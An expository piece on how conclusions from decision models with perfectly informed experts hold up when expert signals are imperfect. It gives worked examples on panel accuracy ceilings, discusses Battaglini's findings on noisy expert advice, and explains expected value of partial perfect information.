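Even a 1% chance of error matters if a mistake causes a large enough loss. Suppose a project gains 100 if it succeeds but loses 10,000 if it fails, and experts who are right 99% of the time predict success. If success and failure were equally likely beforehand, the project would have an expected loss of 1, but a model that assumes perfect signals would show an expected gain of 100 and favor going ahead.

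### Does the conclusion survive an imperfect signal?

To find out, the modeller can replace the perfect signal with one that is right with probability e and reduce e gradually from 1. The experts should all share the remaining error, because if their errors are independent, a large panel will average them out and reducing e will barely change the pooled forecast.

The aim is to find the value of e at which the conclusion changes, then compare it with the data. Suppose a firm can pay 30 for a large panel to advise on the project that gains or loses 100. With perfect signals the advice is worth 50, so the firm should hire the panel. If accuracy has a ceiling of e, the advice is worth 50(2e − 1), which is less than 30 when e is below 0.8. The firm should still hire the panel if similar panels have a ceiling of about 0.95, but not if their ceiling is about 0.75, however many experts it adds.

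Theoretical conclusions should also be tested with imperfectly informed experts. In some models with perfectly informed experts, the decision maker can learn everything they know. Battaglini (2004), in *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts*, shows that this is never possible when several biased experts have noisy information. But he finds an equilibrium in which the outcome approaches the ideal as the experts' signals become more precise, so the conclusion from perfect-information models can still be roughly right when experts are very well informed.

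Battaglini also found that the losses from poor communication approach zero as the number of experts grows, even if each expert's information is very noisy. However, honest communication can't correct evidence that misleads everyone. A modeller applying this result to a real panel would need to check what happens when the experts share errors.

The data often leave the ceiling uncertain. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes how to measure how much this uncertainty matters, using the expected value of partial perfect information. This is the most anyone could gain from learning one uncertain number in a model.

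For example, suppose a large panel costs 20 and its ceiling is equally likely to be 65% or 85%. The advice is worth 15 in the first case and 35 in the second, so hiring the panel brings an average gain of 5. A firm that knew the ceiling would hire the panel only if it was 85%, for an average gain of 7.5. The firm should therefore spend at most 2.5, the difference between the two gains, on estimating the ceiling for this one decision.
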